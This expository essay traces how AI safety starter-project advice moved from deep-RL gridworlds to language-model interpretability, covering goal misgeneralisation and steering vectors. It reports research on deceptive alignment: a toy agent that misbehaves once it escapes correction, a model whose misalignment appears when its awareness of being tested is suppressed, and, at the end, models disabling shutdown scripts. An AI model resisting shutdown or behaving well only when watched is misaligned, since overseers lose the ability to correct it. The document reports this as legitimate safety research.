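In another proposal, objective unidentifiability, the experimenter trains an agent in an environment where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then tests it where those goals require different behavior. If the agent still earns the true reward, it has learned the intended goal, at least for this test. If it wanders or gets stuck, its abilities haven't carried over. If it competently pursues one of the other goals, its abilities have carried over but it has learned the wrong objective, which is the result Hubinger was looking for. Repeating the test with larger networks or different designs could show which substitute goals agents tend to learn.

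In a third proposal, Hubinger suggested having a language model take actions in an environment, inferring from its behaviour what objective it seemed to pursue, and comparing that with an agent trained directly on the reward. His simplest example was to test whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could play chess, or a new game whose rules it had just read. Success would suggest that training on text alone had taught the model some way of searching for good moves. He thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show clear goal-directed behaviour, but might show the beginnings of it.

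A reader drafting a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* doubted that 2019 techniques could produce the powerful learned search behind the worst inner alignment failures. They still thought it useful to start classifying failures, which the unidentifiability experiment could do with much simpler agents.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Two years later, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) carried out a version of that experiment in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go right.

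They trained each agent with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, 200 times as many steps as Leike and colleagues used for their gridworld agents. A run took about 30 hours on a powerful graphics processor. The variety matters because an agent that had only memorised a few routes would fail in a new level for that reason alone. They then placed the coin in random reachable positions and observed how the agents behaved.

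The agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure and later adopted the name goal misgeneralisation, which means that a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

They also checked which wrong goal the agent had learned. Across 950 images from the game, PPO's critic, which estimates how promising each situation is, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not it contained a coin. An agent that aimed for what its critic valued would stop at the final wall. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the end of the level.

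A fair objection is that the agent could not have learned from training which goal was the right one. Koch and colleagues accept this, but reply that real tasks have many goals that coincide in training and may diverge later. Their reply is more convincing in light of further experiments, in which they placed the coin randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often. Varied training can therefore help, provided the designer knows what to vary.

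Another experiment used two goals that didn't match perfectly. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Keys had never earned a reward by themselves, but they had been scarce in training.

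Hubinger's original worry was that agents might search for plans that served an inner goal. Koch and colleagues state that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address this. Hubinger had expected that such an experiment might need a network with an optimisation procedure built into one of its layers, but an ordinary network was enough for the simpler finding.

The work began at AI Safety Camp, where new collaborators form teams and try safety research. This camp ran online for four months. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as the team, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey, who devised the CoinRun test, was on another team at the same camp. Koch and Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure, and Hubinger and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, advised them. jbkjr and Langosco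 (2021) published the results online on 23 June in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*.

The project came out of a programme for newcomers trying out the field, but five people shared the work, with outside funding and guidance from experienced researchers. One person with a laptop and a free month could have copied the idea on a smaller scale, but probably not the whole paper.

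### Were newcomers told to build gridworlds?

There is much stronger evidence from this period for advice to learn deep RL than for advice to "build a gridworld", as people sometimes summarise it. The 80,000 Hours guide, the podcast, Achiam's essay and OpenAI's workshop all date from within about four months of each other and addressed people entering the field, and at least two learners wrote up what happened when they followed them. The usual environments were Cartpole and Atari. One of Achiam's debugging tasks, FrozenLake, is a gridworld, but he recommended it because an agent should learn it quickly, and it has no hidden performance score or safety problem.

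Advice to run safety experiments in toy environments is harder to find. The gridworld suite by Leike and colleagues was a research tool that beginners could also use, and organisers of the 2018 hackathon gave it to them. Hubinger's list is closer to direct advice, but it mentions gridworlds only once, in a question about whether someone could use them to reproduce examples of a cleaning robot with the wrong goal. People may have given more advice of this kind in emails and conversations, which leave less of a record than guides.

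The other teams at AI Safety Camp give some idea of what people trying out the field did when they chose their own projects. Of the six summaries in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, five concern agents that act for rewards, and none mentions a language model. One of the five describes a gridworld whose agent could ask a safe mentor for help while it learned to avoid cliffs at the edge of the board. The agent eventually stopped asking and outperformed the mentor, and it never fell off. The sixth team studied whether dividing a neural network into modules would make it easier to interpret.

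## Project lists from 2021 to early 2023, when both kinds stood side by side

By spring 2021, a newcomer could find a gridworld project and a GPT-3 project on the same short list. In *AI Safety Research Project Ideas*, Owain Evans and Stuart Armstrong, both researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered to work with students, postdocs or summer fellows for two to six months. Armstrong proposed three projects, one of them set in gridworlds. Evans proposed work on large language models, including GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2.

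### Gridworlds and GPT-3 on one list

Armstrong wanted to know how much an observer has to assume about an agent to infer its preferences from its behaviour. Earlier work had shown that nobody can deduce an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour alone. If an agent keeps walking to an apple two cells away and ignores a cake six cells away, it may prefer apples, or it may prefer cake but plan only three moves ahead and so never consider the cake. It would make the same moves on this board in either case, however long anyone watched. An observer who knows about the three-move limit can at least tell that this board can't show which one it prefers, and can move the cake closer.

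The project would start with simulated agents whose preferences and biases the programmer had chosen. The programmer would then train a classifier to infer the preferences from the agents' behaviour, giving it a different set of true assumptions each time, and compare the results. Armstrong hoped to learn which assumptions help most and how many the classifier needs. He expected a computer science paper and some example agents that other people could build on.

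His other two projects were more conceptual. One was about how an AI system might extend human values to situations that existing concepts don't cover. The other was about the risk that teaching an AI system enough about people to infer their preferences could make it more powerful faster than it made it safer.

Evans was much less specific. He had projects in mind but discussed them only with applicants, and he was open to their own proposals.

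| Part | Armstrong's gridworld project | Evans's language-model projects |
|---|---|---|
| System | Simulated agents with known preferences and biases | Existing models such as GPT-3 and Google's T5 |
| Tools | Code for the boards and agents, and a classifier | Left open; experience of applying or training language models would help |
| Question | Which assumptions, and how many, does a classifier need to infer preferences? | What would make models more accurate, reliable, helpful and transparent? What are the limits of the current approach? |
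| Skills asked for | No separate list; mostly programming, with some reading on control systems | Some machine learning and ease with new research papers, but no formal credential |

Evans also welcomed a background in analytic philosophy or formal logic, which would help in deciding what counts as a transparent answer. In Armstrong's project, the programmer wrote the agents' preferences and so can mark every guess as right or wrong. A newcomer working on GPT-3's helpfulness would first have to decide what helpful means, collect suitable questions and find someone to judge the answers, but the results would apply to a system people were already using.

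On 26 May 2021, a member of an online forum for alignment researchers asked for concrete project ideas that one person or a small team could carry out with current technology. Hubinger replied with two of his lists of inner-alignment experiments, including the 2019 one described earlier. He called them "somewhat outdated at this point" but thought they still contained some interesting ideas.

Hubinger gave no reason for this, so it may not have been a judgment on toy environments. A proposed experiment also goes out of date once somebody has done it. Four weeks after the question appeared, Koch and Langosco published their results on the agent that ran past the coin, an experiment that came from one of the ideas on the 2019 list.

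### Rogers-Smith puts language models first

Advisers expressed a clearer preference in 2022. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith told aspiring engineers to replicate a few foundational papers in a subfield where they might want to work. He suggested projects in three subfields, starting with language models. Beside the heading for reinforcement learning, he wrote "I probably wouldn't start with these".

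| Subfield | Easier projects | Harder projects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Train a small GPT-2 from scratch using existing code | Write the network yourself; fine-tune a model on human preferences |
| Reinforcement learning | Replicate DQN, PPO or A3C, a relative of A2C | Replicate deep RL from human preferences, or an algorithm that imitates an expert |
| Computer vision | Train a network to recognise handwritten digits | Alter images to fool a classifier, then try to defend it |

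He also suggested an experiment on grokking, which is when a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right after much more training.

Rogers-Smith called his suggestions "pretty off-the-cuff", so their exact order shouldn't carry too much weight. He still linked to Olsson's 2018 guide and OpenAI's Spinning Up course and, like Olsson, advised people to show a lab their plan before spending a couple of hundred hours on replications.

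Rogers-Smith's language-model projects still involved a lot of building. Training even a small GPT-2 from scratch is closer to the Atari reimplementation of 2018 than to a weekend spent on a model that somebody else has trained. The project on human preferences also required some of the same algorithms. One paper he suggested as a template, by Ziegler and colleagues, used PPO to fine-tune GPT-2 on a reward learned from people's choices between pieces of text.

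80,000 Hours, which had published Olsson's guide, later thanked Rogers-Smith in its career review *AI safety technical research* for his help and his article.

### Mukobi gives transformers a level of their own

Gabriel Mukobi's 2022 guide, *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, has seven levels, like a role-playing game. He estimated that each would take at least 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 in all. That is far more than the 200 hours in Olsson's guide, but Olsson wrote for software engineers, while Mukobi's readers might not yet know how to program.

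Reinforcement learning first appears at level 4, on deep learning. Mukobi asked readers to complete one to three projects at that level, each taking 10 to 20 hours, in at least one subfield. The options were reinforcement learning, language processing and computer vision, so a reader could finish the level without training an agent.

Level 5 covers only transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and most other large language models. Mukobi gave them a separate level because they produced the best results on most deep-learning benchmarks and because safety organisations studying current models "practically all focus on transformers for their research".

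The main exercise at this level is to write GPT-2, or Google's language model BERT, from scratch. The most distinctive part to write is attention, which lets the network use information from other words when it processes a given word. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query q, the key k and the value v. It compares the current word's query with the key of each word j that it can see, and turns the results into weights:

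wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum runs over all the visible words i. The output is the weighted average of the values, Σ wⱼvⱼ. In "The cat slept because it", if the scaled scores at "it" are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "slept", and we ignore the other words, "cat" gets 88% of the weight and "slept" gets 12%, so the output mostly carries information from "cat". A transformer repeats this many times, with different learned numbers each time.

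Mukobi recommended testing the new code by loading the published weights into it and checking that its results matched the reference model's. This is a much better test than a newcomer to deep RL usually has. If the two programs produce different numbers for the same sentence, beyond rounding, there is a bug, and comparing them layer by layer shows where the difference begins. Each check takes seconds on a small model, while Rahtz had needed several long runs to test a single change. But someone who loads published weights gets no practice at working out why a network won't learn.

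RL appears again at level 6, as one of several areas from which readers can choose papers to reimplement. Level 7 is about original experiments, and Mukobi's headings for open questions there cover interpretability, robustness and adversarial training, but not RL.

Mukobi wrote that he was not yet a research engineer. He based the guide on other career guides and on conversations with staff at most of the organisations doing empirical safety work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research. His claim about their focus is therefore reasonably well informed, though it is a student's summary rather than a survey.

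### Could a deep-RL specialist still get a job?

One reader of Mukobi's guide had just finished the level 4 projects in RL and planned to go straight to level 6. The RL material hadn't covered transformers, and the guide made the reader wonder whether to learn about them first.

Mukobi replied that someone who specialised in traditional deep RL could quite plausibly still become a very employable research engineer, as Ziegler and several other professionals seemed to have done. But Mukobi added that this might be changing, because most new RL papers seemed to include a transformer. When asked for examples, Mukobi listed two papers. In *A Generalist Agent*, DeepMind used one transformer to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. *Decision Transformer* treats RL as predicting the next item in a sequence, much as a language model predicts text.

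This exchange is weak evidence about the job market, since neither person said they hired engineers. Another commenter on *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* said they did hire engineers, and was happy to take people with good machine-learning skills who were rusty on the basics of AI safety. That commenter expressed no preference between RL and language models.

The employers' own hiring tests also mostly favored neither reinforcement learning nor language models. Rogers-Smith quoted DeepMind as saying it would probably interview someone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. The test in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021), by Andy Jones of Anthropic, was whether someone could write a contribution to a major machine-learning library. A good deep-RL engineer could pass either test. Only the Redwood Research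 employee whom Rogers-Smith quoted mentioned transformers, saying that anyone who could implement one should probably already be talking to Redwood.

### A list that kept everything

Jakub Kraus posted a broader list of exercises and projects in January 2023. He highly recommended Mukobi's guide and included Hubinger's inner-alignment experiments, a set of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, several hackathons, and the study of language models from their outputs alone. He also suggested implementing a key paper in deep reinforcement learning.

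Kraus was collecting suggestions and didn't rank most of them, so an entry on his list is weaker evidence of a recommendation than a level in Mukobi's guide. Such lists also tend to keep old advice in circulation. A beginner reading Kraus's would have found the 2018 project and the 2022 projects together, with little to indicate that some advisers by then preferred to start with language models. A later collection, *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*, avoided this by generally leaving out anything older than 2024.

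### What changed the advice

The move to language models has several plausible causes, most of which overlap. The most obvious is GPT-3. OpenAI opened an API for it to selected users in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021, so a newcomer could study a capable system without training anything. Evans named GPT-3 as an example of what he wanted to work on.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave the clearest example of a project that depended on this access. In *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, Shlegeris (2022) compared interpretability to neuroscience and proposed a counterpart to psychology, in which people would work out how models function by watching what they do. A black-box investigator might look for fairly natural text that makes a model behave very strangely. Shlegeris was studying the smallest version of GPT-2 and thought that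 someone who had played with it for a long time could suggest behaviours worth explaining.

Shlegeris thought the work would suit analytical people who loved thinking about language but didn't love mathematics or computer science. Few such people could have followed the advice of 2018. People trying this work could start in the OpenAI playground, a web page for typing prompts to a model, although he thought simple custom tools would help. He said he would probably fund people to try it for at least a few months.

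Models that anyone could download also mattered. OpenAI had released the full weights of GPT-2 by the end of 2019, and both Rogers-Smith and Mukobi built exercises around it. GPT-J, a larger open model from the research group EleutherAI, appeared in June 2021, too late to explain the list by Evans and Armstrong, and EleutherAI's Pythia models appeared in 2023, after all the guides described here. The software may have been as important as the weights. Someone replied in the comments on Mukobi's guide that the company Hugging Face had "pretty much" a monopoly on tools that made large transformers easy to work with.

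Other people argued that existing language models were good for practising alignment. In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed projects on models that already contained more knowledge than some of their supervisors had. For example, a model trained on a great deal of medical text might still give a patient poor advice because it had learned to imitate whatever people write online. Researchers would try to get the model to use its medical knowledge, and find a way to tell whether it had.

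One of her suggestions, called sandwiching, is a way to test this. The experimenter chooses a subject the model knows better than laypeople do but less well than experts do. Laypeople try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and an expert then marks the results. If their method works, it might also help people supervise a system that no expert can check.

Cotra thought such projects resembled the long-term problem more closely than a game like Go did. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go far better than any person, but its developers could train it on wins and losses, which a computer scores perfectly. Nobody has an equivalent score for medical advice. This is a direct argument for choosing language over games, at least for anyone who wants to study supervision. It reached people who were collecting project ideas, including the person who asked for suggestions in May 2021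 and gave sandwiching as an example.

One objection is that companies would do this work anyway, since useful models sell. Rohin Shah's summary of Cotra's case in the Alignment Newsletter includes the reply that companies would by default make their models larger, which the proposal didn't count as alignment work. That reply looks weaker now that AI companies routinely train their models on human feedback. The objection matters less for a starter project, which can teach someone a great deal even if a company is doing the same thing on a larger scale.

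Shah began the summary with the complaint that good safety work is hard to do without feedback. With real models, researchers could try out alignment methods and see whether they worked. Newcomers could also get results sooner. Mukobi originally suggested that reimplementing a paper should take 10 to 20 hours. A reader objected that most estimates they had seen were much higher, including one of 220 hours, though most of those concerned RL. Mukobi accepted that the figure was probably too low and removed it. He added that testing a new training algorithm takes much longer than testing an interpretability method on a trained model.

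The guides mention only some of these causes. Mukobi cited the performance of transformers and the focus of safety organisations. Rogers-Smith gave no reason alongside his warning about RL, but he linked to papers on the difficulty of replicating RL results and cited Rahtz's project as evidence that implementing papers is "very educational, but hard, especially in deep RL". Neither gave the API or downloadable weights as a reason for the change, although many of the projects would have been impossible without them.

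The work of the safety organisations is probably the best-supported explanation, partly because it also accounts for the older advice. Ziegler studied deep RL in 2018 because the team he wanted to join used it. Rogers-Smith and Mukobi still told people to practise what the teams did, and by 2022 most of those teams were working on language models. But this explanation is incomplete, since the teams had presumably changed direction for some of the other reasons, such as what GPT-3 could do.

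### Why some people kept building small worlds

Armstrong's project shows that gridworlds kept the advantage of letting the experimenter know exactly what the agent wants. Another advantage is that an agent in a game can act over many steps and get in its operators' way. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* used an open-source game similar to Minecraft to study corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets its operators update it or shut it down. The researchers hoped to demonstrate failures of corrigibility in standard RL systems and then develop ways to prevent them. They also planned experiments on interpretability and goal misgeneralisation. First, though, they had to connect the game to RL software and train some basic agents, so anyone joining then would have done much the same engineering as a newcomer in 2018.

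A small world can also let people inspect a theoretical worry directly. In 2022, one forum contributor spent about four hours building a gridworld agent that would behave well only while people could still correct it. The agent started at the corner of a grid. Its score rose as it moved up and fell if it strayed from the diagonal. During training, every run ended at row 5, and from row 6 onward the agent's behavior was unconstrained.

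The contributor let the agent plan 12 steps ahead and gave it accurate knowledge of when people could still control it. The agent also had its own estimate of the score, which could differ from the real score. In the first version, the agent stayed close to the diagonal until it was out of human control, then went somewhere else entirely. The contributor hoped that sceptics would find this easier to discuss than a purely theoretical argument.

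Then the contributor found a bug. While planning, the agent could alter its estimate of the score to favour whatever it was already doing, which made it more likely to misbehave. After the fix, only two of 20 runs showed the deceptive pattern. Eleven were mostly or fully aligned, and in the other seven the agent either misbehaved openly or made little progress. One reader also found it hard to tell which parts of the agent's behaviour were learned and which the contributor had hand-coded.

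## Interpretability libraries as a first project, from 2022

Rogers-Smith and Mukobi both asked newcomers to write a transformer. From 2022, anyone who mainly wanted to study a transformer's internals could start with TransformerLens instead. Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, created this free library for experiments on language models. It loads a pretrained model, records any activation the user chooses, and lets them change that activation and run the model again.

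Ordinary software for running a language model returns text or probabilities, and reading the activations, the numbers the model computes in between, takes extra programming. TransformerLens lets the user attach a hook, a short function that runs when the computation reaches a chosen point. The hook can save the activation at that point or replace it before the computation continues.

Beginners usually start with the residual stream. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word), and every layer adds its own result to the list:

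h after the layer = h before the layer + what the layer computes

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 48 layers and represents each token with 1,600 numbers at each layer. A four-token prompt therefore produces about 307,000 numbers in the residual stream alone. Saving them all takes one run, but deciding which to look at is the hard part.

By September 2025, Nanda was recommending TransformerLens for intricate experiments on models of up to about nine billion parameters, and another library, nnsight, for larger ones. The developers of nnsight host some models, including a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, so a newcomer can change the activations of such a model without renting the hardware to run it.

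### Three techniques and the questions they answer

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies one activation from the first run into the second. Suppose the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. If copying the activation raises the second figure from −4 to 2, it restores six of the eight points, or 75% of the gap between the two prompts.

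A linear probe is a weaker test that shows only whether an activation contains a piece of information. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so the classifier that distinguished French from English in the earlier example could be a linear probe.

Both techniques require the experimenter to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is for finding out which concepts a model's activations represent when nobody has labelled them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands:

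h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f is the amount of it in the activation. Training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many directions at once, so nearly every f is zero. The researcher guesses what a direction stands for by reading the texts in which its f is largest. Training a sparse autoencoder can take a lot of computing, so Nanda only asks beginners to use an existing one.

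He wants newcomers to be able to code all three techniques on a model like GPT-2 Small, with as much help from documentation and AI assistants as they like. For practice, he recommends ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. He considers writing a small transformer and the first three parts of the interpretability basics essential, ranks the chapter on patching next, and says readers can skim or skip the opening of the chapter on sparse autoencoders.

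### Making GPT-2 happier

The weekend project from the opening section is an exercise in a guide for newcomers that Nanda updated in September 2025. The beginner asks a language model, through an API, to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. They run all 64 through a small model, such as GPT-2 Small, and save the residual stream at a middle layer. Nanda advises leaving out each prompt's first token, which often has unusually large activations. The steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

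v = mean activation on happy prompts − mean activation on sad prompts

The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as being in English. It leaves everything that differs between them on average, which may include more than happiness. If the happy prompts are all about parties and the sad ones about hospitals, v will contain some of both subjects. Pairing prompts on the same subject, such as winning and losing a match, reduces this problem.

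While the model writes new text, a hook replaces each activation h at that layer with

h + a·v

where a sets the strength. Suppose activations had only three numbers, with a happy average of (2, 1, 5) and a sad average of (−1, 1, 4). Then v is (3, 0, 1). With a at 0.5, an activation of (1, 2, 3) becomes (2.5, 2, 3.5). The second number stays the same because it didn't distinguish happy prompts from sad ones. A judge model then rates the answers for happiness, with and without steering.

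A higher rating alone doesn't show that the vector works as intended. A careful beginner would also try random vectors of the same length as v, to see whether they have a similar effect. They would test several values of a and check that the text still makes sense. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of 10.

| Strength a | Happiness, steering with v | Happiness, random vectors | Fluency, steering with v |
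|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The happiness score is highest at a strength of 20, but the text is incoherent by then. A judge model may well give a high happiness rating to the word "wonderful" repeated 50 times. The better result is at a strength of 5, where v raises happiness by 2.6 points and lowers fluency by 0.6, while random vectors make almost no difference. With 20 test prompts, the whole table needs only 140 short answers.

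Early experiments with the method show why these checks are worth the trouble. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed vectors from single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". In one test on GPT-2 XL, they added a wedding vector at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and counted the wedding words in 100 completions for each position. The averages were 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87. The end position had the highest count, but it was also the only one that produced incoherent text.

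The effect of a given strength was also hard to predict. A different wedding vector worked at a strength of 4 but made the text unreadable at 100, while an anger vector left it readable at 2,000. The team couldn't explain the difference. A random vector as long as the anger vector barely changed the output, but one ten times longer changed it noticeably. Some vectors failed, and about an hour's effort produced none that made the model speak French.

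With little extra work, the beginner can also compare steering with a prompt that starts in a cheerful tone, leaving the activations alone. Nanda points out that steering competes with prompting and fine-tuning as a way of changing behaviour. If the prompt works just as well, the beginner has still learned to handle activations but hasn't found a better way to get cheerful text.

### The maze behind the method

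Some of the people who steered GPT-2 had earlier steered an RL agent in a maze. Lauro Langosco had worked on the coin experiment, and he and his colleagues trained the agent to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. This was another case of goal misgeneralisation.

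In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict whether the agent would pursue the cheese or the corner in 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them. Three distances predicted the choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to it.

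The researchers then looked at the activations about halfway through the network, which formed 128 grids of 16 by 16. By eye, they found 11 grids with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether these grids affected the agent's choices, they used a form of activation patching, replacing the grids' values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The grids therefore mostly carried the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

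Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the agent to a new place. Mini and colleagues measured how readily it took the direct path to a target, averaged over all the open squares of small mazes. The score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found.

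Alex Turner, who worked on both projects, describes how they also steered the agent with a "cheese vector", the activations in a maze with cheese minus those in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved made it ignore the cheese. A second vector drew it to the top-right corner, and the two could partly be combined. This is the same method as in the happiness exercise, but with mazes instead of prompts.

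One reader suggested that the corner vector might change what the network perceives rather than its goals. The agent would then head for the corner because it detected an open path further in that direction. Similarly, the happiness vector may only make GPT-2 continue a prompt as if it came from a cheerful web page. Neither steering result alone settles the question.

Turner and colleagues practised steering on an agent in a toy maze before they applied it to language models. The agent came from earlier research on goal misgeneralisation. Other researchers had already steered language models with vectors found by optimisation, and had edited faces in generated images by adding a "smile vector". Turner and colleagues instead got their vectors from ordinary runs of the model, without any training, which made each attempt much faster.

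### Nanda's three stages

In the 2025 guide, Nanda advises newcomers to learn the minimum and then start doing research, first on projects they expect to throw away.

| Stage | Length | What the newcomer does |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most a month | Codes a transformer, learns the main techniques and one library, skims papers |
| Mini-projects | 1–5 days each, for 2–4 weeks | Extends a published result or explores something odd, then reviews what went wrong |
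| Sprints | 1–2 weeks each | Tries more ambitious ideas, drops most of them and writes up the best |

Nanda counts a month as about 200 working hours, the same as the minimum Olsson gave in 2018 for preparing for a job. Nanda's readers, however, should be ready to run their own small experiments by the end of that time.

He recommends this order mainly because some skills produce feedback faster than others. A newcomer finds out within minutes or hours whether an experiment runs, but may need weeks to learn which experiments to prioritise and months to learn to come up with good ideas. He therefore suggests practising the fast skills first and borrowing ideas from published papers. He also advises trying another approach after two hours of learning nothing, and looking for a quicker alternative before starting any experiment longer than 30 minutes. Runs in the RL projects of 2018 lasted for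 hours, so few people doing them could have kept their experiments under 30 minutes.

One of Nanda's suggested mini-projects starts from the finding that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Repeating the experiment on a new model is fairly easy because the newcomer can reuse the data, but finding a direction for another concept is harder. Another project is to rebuild probes that distinguish true statements from false ones on a newer model and try to break them. In a third, the newcomer tries as many methods as possible to discover the secret word that other researchers have trained a model to keep.

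In September 2025, Nanda's default models for these projects were the Qwen3 family, with Gemma 3 as a decent choice for people who didn't need a model that reasons before it answers. Qwen3 came in many sizes and could reason or answer directly. Most of its models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time but needs enough memory to hold them all. Nanda warned that the best open model changes often, so these criteria will probably stay useful for longer than these particular recommendations.

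He also warned that each family of models has its own format for marking who is speaking in a conversation. A model given the wrong format may still answer, only somewhat worse, so a newcomer may not notice that the results are wrong. Interpretability projects are faster than deep RL projects, but errors can go unnoticed in both.

### How the 200 problems aged

Nanda had earlier given newcomers a much longer list of problems. At the end of 2022 he began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with chapters on subjects including toy language models, algorithmic problems and how models change during training. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* let people sort the problems by difficulty and see who was already working on each one.

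The algorithmic problems were especially good for beginners, and in a 2023 talk Nanda recommended projects like these to people who had never done interpretability before. His example was a tiny transformer that learns to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. He found that the transformer represents each number as a rotation around a circle. If 113 steps make a full turn, then 100 steps plus 20 more end at step 7. When he deleted the parts of the network that played no role in this explanation, its performance sometimes improved.

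By July 2024, newer lists were replacing Nanda's. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research's Interpretability Team* (Sharkey, 2024) offered ideas that the team, part of a safety organisation, had no time to pursue. The team credited Nanda's list with helping people enter the field, but noted that it was more than a year and a half old and that many of its ideas were no longer at the frontier. In that time, sparse autoencoders had gone from a minor topic to one of the field's main interests.

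Sparse autoencoders soon lost some of their appeal too. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a machine-learning workshop, Nanda (2024) reviewed how well they had worked and what their biggest problems were. In his 2025 guide, he described small refinements of them as the tail end of a fad. He also no longer recommended studying toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own line of work, because he doubted that further findings would carry over to real models.

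Some earlier findings from tiny models had carried over. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic studied two-layer transformers and found induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They later found the same behaviour in models with 13 billion parameters. A toy model can reveal something general, but it is hard to know in advance which one will.

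None of this matters much for a project whose only purpose is learning. Nanda put his warnings about fads after the mini-project stage because he thought beginners shouldn't worry about novelty. Someone who works out today how a small network adds numbers will learn as much as a beginner did in 2023, but will have more trouble getting anyone to read the result.

### The turn away from full reverse-engineering

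Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a larger change: Nanda's team would no longer make explaining a whole network in human terms its main goal. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and added a note about the change to his guide for newcomers.

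Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. A Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on them, often measuring how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. The team learned more by trying them on tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

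The team's leading example of the new approach used a steering vector. Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Lindsey's team had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, using the same arithmetic as a beginner's weekend exercise, and it worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders.

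The controls were harder because the vector might have contained some misalignment of its own and caused the bad behaviour directly. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but says it is important to check. Testing a random vector can't rule this out, because the worry is what else this particular vector contains.

The change affects which model newcomers study and which method they try first. Google DeepMind's team leaves toy models and GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to explore, because they are so far from current systems that a finding may be a quirk of the small model. Both are still fine for exercises, and Nanda's guide uses GPT-2 Small for several. The team also recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones, even if that means not examining the model's internals at all.

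Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A newcomer with only API access could have run this test, which was decisive for Gemini. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion about priorities may not explain every model's behaviour.

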